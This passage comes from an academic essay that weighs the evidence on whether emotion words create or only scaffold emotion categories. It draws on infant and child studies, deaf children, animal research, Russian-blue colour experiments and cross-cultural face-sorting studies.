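Russell and Widen also found, in 2002, that two- and three-year-olds sorted faces more accurately into a box marked with a word, such as "angry", than into one marked with an angry face. This is called the label superiority effect. Age cannot explain it, because the researchers varied the box. The effect shows that a word is a good way to call up a category a child already has, but not that the word created the category. A child who had never learned "angry" would have gained nothing from hearing it. The link between vocabulary and narrower categories would support the scaffolding claim more directly, but the evidence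 for it is still only correlational.

In *Sorting Out Emotions*, Price, Ogren and Sandhofer (2022) had two- and three-year-olds sort thirty photographs of adult faces into three buckets, each marked with an emoji. For a randomly chosen half of the children, the experimenter named the buckets ("afraid faces go here"). For the other half, she said only that these kinds of faces went there. Among the 64 children who sorted happy, sad and angry faces, the words made no reliable difference. Another 64 sorted surprised, disgusted and frightened faces, whose names children learn later. Those who heard the words sorted 17.8 faces correctly on average, compared with 14.4 for the others and ten expected from guessing.

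Price and colleagues take this as support for the theory of constructed emotion, because basic emotion theorists do not expect words to affect how children sort such faces. The result counts against a strictly non-interactive reading, but it is weaker evidence about how categories form, because "afraid" may have told the children what a small yellow drawing was meant to show. The effects of words did not differ reliably between the two studies, so the apparent advantage for unfamiliar emotions is uncertain. Each study also excluded 14 two-year-olds who failed a practice task with animals, which leaves out the children who find sorting hardest.

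At the end, the researchers asked the children how each emoji felt. Even those who had heard "afraid", "disgusted" and "surprised" throughout the task named fewer than half correctly. Hearing the words had still improved their sorting, so children may benefit from words they only partly understand and can't yet produce.

### One word for unlike things

If words are the "glue" of emotion concepts, they must do more than remind children of what they already know. Experiments with objects provide the main evidence that a shared word can lead a child to group unlike things.

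In Fei Xu's 2002 experiments, nine-month-olds saw objects appear one at a time from behind a screen. If they heard two different words, they expected to find two objects there. Two different tones, sounds or expressions of emotion did not have this effect. Infants this young seem to treat a new word as a sign of a different object.

In 2008, Kim Plunkett and colleagues showed that a single word can lead infants to group things they would otherwise separate. Ten-month-olds saw cartoon creatures whose tails, heads and other features varied. Without words, the infants divided the creatures into two groups. When the same made-up word accompanied every creature, they treated them all as one kind. A child who hears "angry" used for both shouting and silence might likewise ignore differences that would otherwise have kept the episodes apart.

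One way a word could do this is by directing attention. Althaus and Mareschal (2014), in *Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*, tracked the eyes of infants learning a new category. Twelve-month-olds learned it when an adult spoke, whether or not she named the objects, but not when they heard non-speech sounds. Only the infants who heard a name were quick to look at the part that the objects shared. This role is causal, because a word can direct a child's attention without becoming part of what the child learns.

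The word might also remain part of the category after learning. In *The nature of label-induced categories*, Pomiechowska, Takács and colleagues (2024) used names to teach infants two new object categories, then recorded their brain activity to find out whether the categories held only visual features. They concluded that infants also represent a symbol for the category as a whole. If so, learning a category by name adds something besides features, which is closer to what the constitutive reading needs. But the researchers allow that the symbol could be non-linguistic, in which case the name would have helped to create it without being part of it.

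In 2019 Katie Hoemann, Fei Xu and Barrett extended these findings to emotion. They suggested that children learn emotion categories the way they learn other abstract categories, by hearing people use the same word for very different events and starting to look for the goal those events share.

Studies with objects give limited support to the hypothesis that words help infants learn emotion categories. Cartoon creatures with different tails still share a general appearance, and infants can see every feature that matters. Episodes of anger may have nothing visible in common. An infant who can group creatures by name might therefore fail to group angry episodes by name, or might need so many examples that she would discover their common goal without the word's help.

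### Telling faces apart before learning their names

Without emotion words, infants can tell some facial expressions apart and match expressions to tones of voice in their first year, and they begin to match emotions to events at around twelve months, according to Ogren and Johnson's (2020) summary of the research.

Researchers usually test whether infants have categories for emotional expressions by showing them several people with the same expression until they look away sooner, and then showing a new expression. If the infants look longer at the new expression but not at a new person with the old one, they have formed a category. By about seven months, infants who have seen a series of angry faces treat happy, sad, frightened and disgusted faces as new. In *Pre-verbal infants perceive emotional facial expressions categorically*, Cong and colleagues found that infants of the same age who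 had grown used to a fearful face preferred a new face from another category, but not one from the same category. They did not find this pattern after happy faces, so the evidence for categories is uneven.

These infants seem to distinguish several unpleasant expressions that two-year-olds group together. Basic emotion theorists can say that infants recognise the emotions from the start and that toddlers only find sorting difficult.

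Constructionists reply that infants respond to facial features without knowing what they mean. An infant may group angry faces by their lowered brows, as she might group cups by their stripes. In the classic study by Rose Caron and colleagues (1985), infants of four to seven months who had seen closed-mouth smiles treated a toothy smile as new. In *Neural responses to happy, fearful and angry faces of varying identities*, Bayet, Perdue and colleagues (2020) found that infants of five and seven months looked longer at the mouths of angry faces, as we would expect if they use the mouth to tell expressions apart. However, several researchers have found that infants can form a category of happy faces from both small and broad smiles. Adults are also sensitive to visible teeth when they sort expressions, so this sensitivity alone doesn't show that infants don't know what a smile means.

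Ruba, Meltzoff and Repacholi (2020), in *Superordinate Categorization of Negative Facial Expressions in Infancy*, tested both the order in which categories develop and the effect of a word. They showed 96 infants, aged 14 or 18 months, photographs of three women who each made two unpleasant expressions, either anger and sadness or disgust and sadness. If the infants had formed a general category of unpleasant faces, a third unpleasant expression should have held their attention no longer than the familiar ones. Instead, they looked at a familiar picture for 7 seconds, at the new unpleasant expression for 13 and at a smile for 16.

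The researchers then repeated the experiment with a voice that said a made-up word, "toma", whenever one of the women made an expression. Now infants who had seen disgust and sadness also treated anger as familiar, looking at it for about 12 seconds and at a smile for 18. The word had no such effect on infants who had seen anger and sadness, perhaps because anger is an agitated state and sadness usually isn't. Almost none of the infants could say an emotion word, and none could say "angry" or "disgusted".

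Because the photographs differed in whether the women showed their teeth, Ruba's team tested 48 more infants with closed-mouth expressions of disgust and sadness. When they heard no word, 14-month-olds looked for similar lengths of time at all the expressions, including the smile. This supports the constructionists' point about features, since removing the teeth seems to have made the expressions much harder to tell apart. When they heard "toma", 14-month-olds again treated the three unpleasant expressions as alike and the smile as different. A direct comparison of the two experiments showed a reliable effect of the word, which had only approached reliability in the earlier comparison (p = .08).

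These results are a problem for both constructionists and some basic emotion theorists. The infants had no broad category such as "unpleasant" until a word helped them form one, whereas constructionists had predicted that infants begin with such categories and that words divide them. *Linguistic and Developmental Influences on Superordinate Facial Configuration Categorization in Infancy* (Ruba, Meltzoff and Repacholi, 2021) likewise starts from evidence that infants group happy or fearful faces before they group faces as positive or negative. But basic emotion theorists who think that words only name categories have no easy explanation of why "toma" had any effect.

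The experiments are stronger evidence that infants lacked a broad category than that they formed narrow ones. In the experiment with 96 infants and no word, infants looked longer at a new woman whose expression they had already seen on others. They may have formed no category at all and simply noticed which pictures were new. When infants did hear a word, it had its effect before the test, because they saw the test pictures in silence. This fits scaffolding, but it doesn't tell us much about whether a category still needs its word once learned.

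Ruba and her colleagues partly reconcile these findings by proposing that habituation experiments depend mainly on what infants see, while sorting tasks depend more on what children know and can say. A child could then move from narrow to broad categories on habituation tasks and from broad to narrow on sorting tasks. The stroke patient LEW sorted badly but seemed to have intact categories, which shows that different tasks can give different results for the same person.

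### Faces that fit events

Walle and Lopez (2020) argue that understanding an emotion means appreciating how a person relates to the events around her, and that telling faces apart does not require this. If infants know which expression goes with which event, sensitivity to visible teeth is not enough to explain their behavior.

In *Infants predict expressers' cooperative behavior through facial expressions*, Kaneshige and Haryu (2017) had 10- and 14-month-olds watch a duck puppet fail to open a box. Then a woman the infants had previously seen either smiling or looking angry helped the duck. The infants looked longer when the angry woman helped, as if they had not expected it. But they could have formed that expectation knowing only that angry people are unpleasant, so a constructionist can accept the result.

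Ruba, Meltzoff and Repacholi's *The Development of Negative Event-Emotion Matching in Infancy* (2020) reports more demanding experiments. Infants aged 10 and 14 months watched someone take a toy away from another person. They expected the person who lost the toy to look angry, but not disgusted. Anger and disgust are both unpleasant, so the infants were using something more specific than pleasantness, before they had learned emotion words. The researchers concluded that infants start to refine broad concepts of affect into more precise emotion concepts in their first two years.

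These experiments are the best evidence so far against the claim that children need emotion words to begin building emotion concepts. But when the event involved a new food instead of a toy, only the 14-month-olds gave some evidence of expecting disgust rather than anger, and 10-month-olds did not expect anger when a person failed to reach a goal. The infants may have expected anger in the toy events simply because they had seen many scowls after quarrels over toys. A constructionist could add that linking one kind of event to one kind of face is far from having a concept that covers shouting, silence and laughter. Infants who cannot speak also hear a great deal of speech, and may understand words long before they say them. The experiments show that a child can get started without emotion words, but leave open how far she could go.

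### Learning the words themselves

Emotion words are hard to learn because they describe something inside a person, which a parent can't hold up and name like a cup. Shablack and colleagues tested whether children use grammar and situations to work out such meanings. Grammar can narrow the meaning of an unfamiliar word like "daxy". Someone who "is daxy" could be tall, cold or happy, while someone who "feels daxy" could be cold or happy. Someone who "feels daxy about" something is almost certainly in some emotional or mental state.

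They had 135 children between three and five watch a conversation containing one of these phrases and then point to one of several pictures of aliens, each showing an emotion, a physical state or an action. Another 113 children also saw a cartoon story, such as one about a character who gets a gold star for her drawing. Children were more likely to choose the emotion when they were older, when the phrase was more informative and when the story suggested an emotion.

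This complicates the "glue" idea. If a child uses a gold star to work out what "daxy" means, her understanding of the situation helps her learn the word, as well as the reverse. She seems to know already that emotions exist and that people have them about events. The experiment also makes language more important in another way, since she uses the grammar of the whole sentence, not just an emotion word, to know what kind of thing to look for.

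Parents supply many of these sentences. A father whose daughter throws her food may ask why she is mad, which connects the word with both her displeasure and what she just did. *The role of language in emotion* cites research by Judy Dunn and colleagues in which children whose mothers used more emotion words with them at 18 months used more themselves at 24 months. In other families, children whose parents discussed emotions more when the children were three understood emotions better at six. These children also differ in many other ways, including the genes they share with their parents, so the findings are consistent with the scaffolding claim but don't establish it.

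Vocabulary continues to matter well after early childhood. In 2017 Erik Nook and colleagues studied how people aged six to 25 represent emotions in relation to one another. Younger children mostly distinguished emotions by pleasantness, while older participants also distinguished them by arousal. The researchers found that growing verbal knowledge statistically accounted for part of this change with age, but reasoning ability and the ability to represent other things along two dimensions did not account for it in the same way.

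This is stronger evidence than a correlation between vocabulary and age, because it rules out some rival explanations. But the study compared different people at different ages and did not change anyone's vocabulary. The result also fits awkwardly with the constructionist view that core affect, whose dimensions are pleasantness and arousal, needs no language. Constructionists could reply that a six-year-old can feel agitated without using agitation to organise what she knows about emotions, and that words help her organise that knowledge. "Toma" may have helped infants in the same way, by drawing their attention to an unpleasantness they could already feel.

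In 2025, Wanze Xie, Seth Pollak and colleagues published a study of children aged five to ten. Recordings of brain activity indicated that even the youngest could distinguish facial expressions. As children grew older, their judgments about emotions depended less on these perceptual differences and more on what they knew about emotions. The early ability to tell faces apart fits Ruba's findings in infants, and the gradual shift toward conceptual knowledge fits what Barrett and Lindquist expect. The study does not show how much of that knowledge came from words.

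### Children who come late to language

More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom do not know a sign language when the child is born. Some of these children have little access to any language for years, though they see well, play with others and live in families that quarrel and celebrate. They come closer than any other group to never learning emotion words.

Late access to language affects how children understand other people's thoughts. In 2007 Brenda Schick and colleagues found that deaf children of hearing parents were late to understand that someone can hold a false belief, whereas deaf children who had learned to sign from deaf parents developed on schedule. Deafness itself was therefore not the cause. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied adults in Nicaragua, where deaf people have created a new sign language since the 1970s. The first signers had few signs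 for mental states and often failed false-belief tests. Two years later they had learned more of these signs and did better on the tests.

Emotions may not work like beliefs, which have no typical face or tone of voice. Studies of how deaf children understand emotion have had mixed results. Hosie and colleagues reported in 1998 that deaf children matched facial expressions about as well as hearing children, while Ludlow and colleagues found in 2010 that deaf children were worse at recognising emotions in faces. Carolien Rieffe and Mark Meerum Terwogt found that deaf children tended to explain emotions by what people wanted. We would expect this from a learner who groups episodes by goals, but these children had some language when researchers tested them.

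If emotion concepts depended entirely on words, children with very little language should be unable to tell anger, fear and sadness apart. No result from deaf children shows a deficit that severe. A moderate delay would fit the view that words are one useful route to emotion concepts, but it could also come from having fewer conversations of any kind. Parents who cannot easily talk with a child may also handle quarrels differently. Few deaf children grow up with no communication, because those without a sign language often invent gestures with their families. Researchers could learn more by comparing deaf children who have the same amount of language but know different numbers of emotion signs.

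Children with language impairments raise a similar problem. Lindquist and her co-authors cite a 2002 study by Fujiki and colleagues suggesting that such children distinguish their feelings only as "good" or "bad". If so, a lack of words may leave a child with only broad feelings, as constructionists expect. But a child who has trouble with language will also have trouble describing her feelings, even if they are specific.

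### What infants and animals can feel

Lindquist's view implies that newborns and other animals have core affect but not discrete emotions. On this view, a hungry baby or a dog at the vet feels bad and agitated but is not angry or afraid as an adult is. West and colleagues accept that finding specific emotions without conceptual knowledge would refute the theory of constructed emotion, and very young infants are an obvious place to look for them.

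Infants' facial expressions do not refute the theory. Camras and Shutter (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Facial Expressions in Infancy* and concluded that infants do not have a fixed set of expressions that always reflect the same discrete emotions. In 2007, Camras and other colleagues tried to frustrate eleven-month-olds in one procedure and frighten them in another. The infants' faces were not distinctively angry or frightened, but the rest of their behaviour differed between the procedures.

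A basic emotion theorist can say that the infants were angry in one case and afraid in the other, and that their faces were not yet good signals. A constructionist can say that the infants may have been in the same unpleasant, agitated state both times, and that they struggled against restraint but shrank from a threat because the situations differed. Both accounts fit the infants' behavior. The same disagreement arises over children born deaf and blind, whom Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed smiling, crying and, when thwarted, frowning and stamping their feet. The children cannot have copied these expressions, so the films are good evidence that some expressions need no learning, but they don't show whether the children felt what a hearing adult calls anger.

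Animals are a cleaner test than infants in one respect, because they will never learn emotion words. In 2001, Lisa Parr showed chimpanzees videos of favourite foods or veterinary procedures and found that they could match the videos to other chimpanzees' facial expressions. Like human infants, the chimpanzees connected faces with events, but they could have done this just by telling pleasant from unpleasant. A more informative experiment would use two unpleasant events, such as losing food to a rival and meeting a snake, and test whether chimpanzees match them to different faces.

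Testing what an animal feels is harder, but one method doesn't need words. In the 1980s Harbans Lal and colleagues trained rats to press one lever after an injection of a drug that causes anxiety and another after an injection of salt water. The rats could choose correctly only by noticing a difference in their own state. Constructionists would expect this, because anxiety and ordinary calm differ in core affect. They would not expect rats to learn to tell the state that follows a threat from the state that follows the theft of food, if both were equally unpleasant and arousing. Researchers would have to match the two states and remove any outside clue. If the rats still learned the distinction and applied it to new threats and thefts, they would be treating fear and anger as different kinds of feeling without having a word for either.

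## Comparisons between languages, with colour as the model

Because researchers can't take language away from healthy adults, they can instead compare adults who grew up speaking different languages. German has separate words for anger and disgust, while Yucatec Maya, a language of southern Mexico, has no words that distinguish them. If emotion words shape what people see, German speakers should see a sharper boundary between angry and disgusted faces than Maya speakers do.

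This comparison draws on linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that people's languages influence how they perceive and think about the world. Psychologists often call it the Whorfian hypothesis, and hardly anyone now defends its extreme form. The disagreement is mostly about whether differences between languages lead to smaller differences in perception, memory or judgment, and in which tasks.

Lindquist and colleagues call their claim consistent with linguistic relativity but distinct from it. The constructionist claim is about how words work in each person's mind, and it could be true even if every language divided emotions in the same way. Speakers of different languages could also have different emotions even if words only influenced emotions from outside. A difference between two groups of speakers is therefore evidence that either words or something else about the two cultures matters,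 but it doesn't show whether words are ingredients of emotions.

### Why researchers study colour

Relativity is easiest to test with colour because experimenters can measure colour. They can order painted chips by hue and lightness and ask people to name each one. For the World Color Survey, speakers of many languages, mostly in pre-industrial societies, named 320 chips covering forty hues at eight levels of lightness. According to *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming*, people experience colour as continuous, but each language divides it into a modest number of categories.

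Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in 1969 that languages do not divide colours arbitrarily. They claimed that languages have between two and eleven basic colour categories and acquire them in a partly fixed order. Languages still put some boundaries in different places. English separates green from blue, but Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, does not, and it has a boundary where English has none.

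An experimenter can therefore choose two pairs of colours that differ by the same amount, one pair that crosses a boundary between a language's colour categories and one pair within a single category. In a typical test, a person briefly sees a colour, then sees it again next to a slightly different one and says which she saw before. English speakers do better when one colour is green and the other blue than when both are green or both are blue. Berinmo speakers do better across Berinmo boundaries but not across English ones, according to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*.

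Steven Pinker argued in 1994 that such results arise because people remember a colour both as an image and as a word, and two fallible memories are better than one. On this explanation, language helps people remember colours without changing how they see them. The same objection applies to the experiments in which emotion words affected people's memory for faces.

### The two Russian blues

Russian has no general word for blue. Its speakers have to call a blue thing *goluboy* if it is lighter or *siniy* if it is darker. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, used this difference to answer Pinker's objection. On each trial, a volunteer saw three blue squares, one above the other two, and had to say which of the lower squares was identical to the upper one. All three stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, so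 the task needed almost no memory, and there was always a right answer.

The researchers made twenty shades, from light to dark blue. After the main task, the Russian speakers sorted them into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and the English speakers sorted them into "light blue" and "dark blue". Both sets of speakers put the boundary in almost the same place. English speakers can clearly tell light blue from dark blue, but they don't have to make the distinction whenever they mention something's colour.

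When the two shades were close together, the 21 Russian speakers in the analysis took 1,164 milliseconds when the shades fell on different sides of their own boundary and 1,288 when both fell on the same side. The 21 English speakers took 900 and 914 milliseconds, which is not a reliable difference. With shades further apart, neither group was faster across the boundary.

The volunteers also did the task while silently rehearsing a string of eight digits, which kept their language system busy, or while remembering a grid of sixteen squares, four of them black. The Russian speakers were still 109 milliseconds faster across the boundary while remembering the grid, but the advantage disappeared while they rehearsed the digits. They were then even slightly slower across the boundary, though this reversal could easily be chance (p = .08).

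However, when the Russian speakers did the task without interference, they were less accurate for close shades across the boundary (87 per cent correct) than within a category (93 per cent). Perhaps they answered faster across the boundary because they were less careful. Winawer and colleagues concluded that such a trade-off couldn't explain the difference between the two groups, but the lower accuracy weakens the case that the speed advantage reflects better vision.

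### What the digits removed

Speaking Russian could affect how someone compares blues in at least two ways. Years of separating *siniy* from *goluboy* could permanently train the visual system. Or the words could become active during each comparison and influence it, which researchers call an "online" effect. Rehearsing digits for a few seconds should not undo a permanent change to the visual system, so Winawer and colleagues favoured the online explanation. Their results could not show whether words affect processing in visual areas through feedback, as the label-feedback hypothesis claims, or affect a later stage at which people decide.

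Rehearsing digits can have this effect even if nobody names the colours on purpose. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* explains that people may use words silently and spontaneously, in which case interference would disrupt a habit rather than a strategy. This bears on Pinker's further suggestion that people use colour names when they have no better idea what the experimenter wants.

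An effect that disappears under verbal interference fits the causal reading best. The Russian speakers who were rehearsing digits could still see the squares and usually matched them correctly, so they did not need the word as an ingredient in seeing the shade. They lost some speed on difficult comparisons. Winawer and colleagues describe the effect as an interaction between vision and language, and write that linguistic representations "meddle" in simple decisions. "Meddle" describes an outside influence more naturally than an ingredient.

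The result also counts against the view that words matter only while people are learning a category. If Russian words had formed the two categories of blue in childhood and then played no further part, the advantage should have survived the digit task. A supporter of the constitutive reading could reply that the word is part of seeing a square *as siniy*, rather than part of seeing its shade, and that the digit task removed this way of seeing. But the experiment measured the category only through the speed advantage, so it doesn't show whether the Russian speakers stopped seeing two kinds of blue or just stopped benefiting from their names.

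### A failure to find the advantage

The evidence for the speed advantage itself has since weakened. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, suspected that some shades were simply harder to compare than others. On a light background, two dark blues are harder to tell apart than two light blues that differ by the same amount of light. Against a background of 43 units of luminance, for example, people can barely tell 6 units from 10 but can easily tell 38 from 42.

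In the 2007 study, the comparisons within a category included more dark blues than the comparisons across the boundary. The Russian speakers were also slower overall than the English speakers, and people who respond slowly tend to show larger differences between easy and hard trials. Dark blues might therefore have slowed the Russian speakers more, which would look like an advantage at the boundary. Each volunteer saw each pair of shades only four times per condition, too few to check this.

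Martinovic and colleagues tested 17 Russian speakers and 18 other speakers of English in Aberdeen, using 15 of the original 20 shades and showing each pair 40 times. The Russian speakers were again slower, by about 112 milliseconds, but neither group was reliably faster across the *siniy*–*goluboy* boundary. Both groups responded more slowly to dark pairs. In a second, preregistered experiment, 20 Russian speakers in Moscow showed no advantage at the boundary either.

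Russian speakers did differ from English speakers when they named colours, switching from *siniy* to *goluboy* more abruptly than English speakers switched from "dark blue" to "light blue". But the Russian speakers moved this boundary when the researchers showed more dark shades than light ones, or the reverse, whereas they left the boundary between *goluboy* and green where it was. So having two words for blue seems to affect how people categorise colours, but to have little or no effect when they only judge whether two colours match.

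These experiments don't settle the matter, because Martinovic and colleagues did not test verbal interference. Their explanation accounts better for the original speed advantage than for its disappearance under interference. Dark blues should be hard to compare whether a person is rehearsing digits or remembering a grid, but only rehearsing digits removed the advantage. That finding comes from 21 people and few trials, so it could be partly chance. The later volunteers also answered much faster, perhaps before words could have an effect, and most of the Russian speakers in Aberdeen had learned a Baltic language as small children.

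Other findings are similarly mixed. Greek also has two words for blue, and *Language and Color Perception* describes a study in which a change from one of these blues to the other produced a larger brain response in Greek speakers than in English speakers. Martinovic and colleagues object that such effects are small and that researchers chose somewhat arbitrarily where and when to measure them. They also report that colour boundaries do not help people detect the smallest visible differences, though people are sometimes faster with larger differences that cross a boundary. Other researchers could not reproduce the finding that category effects are stronger on the right side of the visual field, which the language-dominant left hemisphere processes.

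Even the positive results vary. In *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, the effects grew as the colours got further apart, and there was no effect at the boundary between purple and pink. Winawer and colleagues had found an effect only for their closer shades. A computer simulation can show that the proposed influence is possible, but it can't show whether Russian speakers see blues differently. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, the Russian version of a network responded to different blues more distinctly than the English version did, while both responded alike to greens.

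### Categories without colour words

Infants respond to colours by category before they can name any. In *Biological origins of color categorization*, Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017) tested babies of four to six months on 13 pairs of hues, using the same looking-time method as the studies of infants and faces. They concluded that infants divide hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These categories resembled those in the vocabularies of 110 languages, and some of the boundaries matched the way cells between the eye and the cortex first encode colour.

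*Color categorization in infants* (Maule and Franklin, 2019) suggests that infants' early colour boundaries may be the starting point for adults' named categories. Brain measurements in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants* (Kuriki, Yang and colleagues, 2016) fit this idea. The brains of infants aged five to seven months responded more when a colour alternated between green and blue than between two greens, although both pairs differed by the same amount. The response appeared on both sides of the brain, which we would not expect if it depended on language.

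However, Skelton and colleagues tested infants from only one culture, as Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do* points out. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, add that infants of several months have already had substantial exposure to a culture. They studied macaques instead, because macaques see colour almost exactly as people do but have no language. In more than 200,000 trials, four monkeys looked at a coloured dot and, after a delay of less than a second, chose the matching colour from four options.

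Colour categories should distort such choices, because people tend to mistake a colour for one nearer the centre of its category. Garside and colleagues compared two models of the monkeys' errors and found that uneven spacing in the set of colours explained the pattern better than the two shared categories, around peach and teal, that the errors had at first suggested. One monkey seemed to have a colour category that the others lacked. The researchers concluded that the capacity to form colour categories is innate, but that sharing them requires cognitive mechanisms such as language.

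The infant and monkey results are hard to reconcile. If early vision creates the boundaries, and monkeys have the same early vision, monkeys should have the categories too. Perhaps infants' looking times reflect differences between colours that have little effect on what an adult monkey remembers, or perhaps infants learn more from their surroundings in a few months than researchers have assumed. The phrase "such as language" also allows for other explanations, since people differ from macaques in many ways.

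An adult patient provides more direct evidence on whether colour categories depend on access to their names. In 2019 Katarzyna Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues described a man known as RDS, who after a stroke had great trouble naming colours such as red or green but could still name black, white and grey fairly well. The stroke had damaged colour areas on the left side of his brain and disconnected those on the right from the language system. On a task that required no names, he could judge fairly well which colours belonged to the same category.

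RDS is a better case than LEW, the anomic patient, in one respect, because he could use his categories deliberately when a task called for it. Neither case can show whether the patient could have formed the categories without names, but RDS's counts strongly against the claim that seeing a colour as a member of a category requires its name at that moment.

On balance, the evidence supports a modest role for words in colour perception. Languages clearly affect how people name and remember colours, and they may affect some quick comparisons, but these effects depend on the task and are sometimes hard to reproduce. People can have colour categories without using colour words, and probably before learning them. Language seems to have more influence on which categories a community agrees on.

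### Agents that learn to agree

*The role of language in emotion* cites a 2005 simulation by Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme that shows one way a community could reach such agreement. The simulated agents played two games. In the first, an agent played alone. It saw several colours and had to find a category that fitted one of them and none of the others. If it failed, it adjusted a category or made a new one.

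In a second game, two agents looked at the same colours. One chose a colour, found a category that distinguished it from the others, and gave its word for that category. The other looked up the word in its own vocabulary and guessed which colour the first agent meant. If the guess was right, both strengthened the link between word and category. If it was wrong, the first agent indicated the colour, and the second adapted.

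The second game aligned the agents' categories through communication, but Steels and Belpaeme also simulated agents that inherited their categories, and these populations came to share them through a kind of evolution, without words. If human infants are born with similar category boundaries, they may need less help from language than the solitary learners did.

Words affect categories in this simulation without being part of them. Each agent stores its categories separately from its vocabulary and connects the two with links of varying strength. If the programmers deleted every word after the agents had reached agreement, the agents could still use their categories to tell colours apart. This is a simple form of the causal reading, and it is also compatible with the view that people need words only to build shared concepts.

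### Sorting faces in Namibia and Boston

Maria Gendron and colleagues (2014) tested whether people in different cultures see the same emotions in faces by comparing Americans with Himba people in Namibia, who speak a dialect of Herero. The Himba have also taken part in colour research, partly because their language has only five colour terms. Both groups sorted photographs of people posing anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness or no emotion, in the same kind of free sorting task used with patients with semantic dementia.

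The Americans made fairly distinct piles for the six expressions, but the Himba did not. The Himba sorted similarly to one another, so they had probably understood the task but used different cues. Some described the faces by what the person seemed to be doing, such as laughing or looking at something, rather than by an emotion.

The researchers also asked some participants to sort the photographs under emotion words, which were translated into Herero for the Himba. Lindquist and colleagues write that the words did not help the Himba. But in the original article, Gendron and her colleagues report that words brought both groups' piles closer to the pattern basic emotion theorists expect, though large differences between the groups remained.

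Constructionists can explain this by saying that a Herero word brings a Herero concept to mind, which need not match the English one. If so, the translated words failed for a different reason than they did with the patient who asked what anger was, since the Himba had concepts of their own. A basic emotion theorist could answer that the Himba know what anger is but don't expect an angry person to scowl like an actor in a photograph. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because it shows which faces people group together, not which emotions they recognise in a real quarrel.

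### Faces that fit a word

In 2012 Rachael Jack and colleagues studied what people expect an emotional face to look like. They showed Chinese and English speakers videos of computer-generated faces that combined muscle movements at random, such as furrowed brows with a wrinkled nose and a smile. Participants said when a face looked happy, surprised, frightened, disgusted, angry or sad. The researchers used these answers to reconstruct the movements that each person associated with each word.

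The English speakers associated a distinct set of movements with each of the six words. The Chinese speakers agreed less with one another, and the movements they associated with surprise, fear, disgust and anger overlapped considerably. Lindquist and colleagues suggest that this may be because the researchers translated the six categories from English, and that Chinese speakers might have agreed more about the emotion terms they use most often.

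This suggestion is plausible, but it weakens the result as evidence that words shape perception. If the translated words matched Chinese concepts badly, the result reflects the translation. The two groups also differ in far more than vocabulary, including how openly people show emotions and which films they watch. In the Russian experiment, researchers tested whether language itself was responsible by having participants rehearse digits. Nobody has done the same for the differences found between Chinese and English speakers in the face study.

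### A boundary without two words

In 2011, Disa Sauter, Olivier LeGuen and Daniel Haun ran a closer equivalent of the colour experiments. They asked German and Yucatec Maya speakers to name the emotions in photographs of faces. The German speakers used different words for anger and disgust, but the Maya speakers did not. The researchers then made graded blends of the expressions, showed participants a blend, and asked them to pick it out from two options after a short delay.

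Both groups found it easier to tell two blends apart when they fell on opposite sides of the boundary between anger and disgust. The effect was equally large in both groups, and as large for anger and disgust as for emotions that the Maya speakers did name separately. Sauter and her colleagues concluded that words do not drive categorical perception of emotional faces, and attributed this perception to evolved mechanisms.

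This is strong evidence against the claim that people need separate words to perceive the boundary between anger and disgust. The evidence is especially useful because the task involved memory, where words could easily have helped. If German speakers had remembered the faces as "angry" and "disgusted", they should have done better than the Maya speakers, but they did not.

Constructionists can reply that the Maya speakers might have had separate concepts that their language doesn't express in single words. They could describe a disgusted person as someone who has smelled something rotten, for example, just as English speakers can describe *Schadenfreude*. Barrett's version of the theory allows this. But constructionists who reply this way give up the claim that a boundary needs its own word, and their claim about concepts becomes harder to test. The boundary may instead have come from the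 photographs. A wrinkled nose and a scowl are different shapes, and a blend halfway between them may look odd to anyone, whatever it means to them.

The result also conflicts with the experiment by Roberson and Davidoff in which saying words aloud removed the boundary between happy and sad faces. If words were responsible for that boundary, it is surprising that Maya speakers had one between anger and disgust without separate words for the two. Researchers could repeat the German and Maya comparison while both groups rehearse digits. If the boundary disappeared only for the German speakers, they would have been relying on words to make a distinction that the Maya speakers made in another way. If it disappeared for both groups, rehearsing digits would probably be interfering with more than naming.

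### One word for grief and anxiety

In 2019 Joshua Jackson and colleagues, including Lindquist, compared emotion vocabularies in 2,474 languages. They looked at colexification, the use of one word for two related meanings. English speakers, for example, can say "upset" for both anger and distress. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* covers both grief and anxiety. The more often languages use one word for two emotions, the closer in meaning those emotions are likely to be.

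Languages from neighbouring regions tended to group emotions in similar ways, but the groupings varied considerably between regions. Languages everywhere still tended to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and highly aroused states from calm ones. They rarely used one word for both anger and joy.

This pattern seems to support constructionism, since the distinctions that all languages share are the two dimensions of core affect. Parkinson points out other interpretations. Speakers of different languages may have different emotions, or everyone may feel pleasure and arousal while particular cultures create the more specific categories. Or everyone may have the same specific emotions, and languages may group them according to what is useful. A society with many kinds of conflict might need several words for kinds of anger, while another might need only one.

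The evidence is therefore about emotion categories as communities name them, and much less about individual instances of emotion. English speakers use "hot" for both chilli and boiling water, but they can tell a spicy soup from a scalding one. A Dargwa speaker might likewise use *dard* for both grief at a funeral and anxiety before a journey, but feel them as quite different states. A separate word does not prove that an emotion is distinct, either. Parkinson notes that "terror" may differ from "fear" only in intensity. On the Micronesian atoll of Ifaluk, *lingeringer* refers to irritation that builds up over a series of small annoyances, and the word may pick out how the irritation developed rather than a particular feeling.

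### Where the comparison with colour breaks down

Some findings about colour also hold for emotional faces. People can see a boundary without having words for what lies on either side of it, and words make more difference when people sort things into categories than when they judge whether two things match. Both findings fit the causal reading without requiring a theory of how emotions differ from colours.

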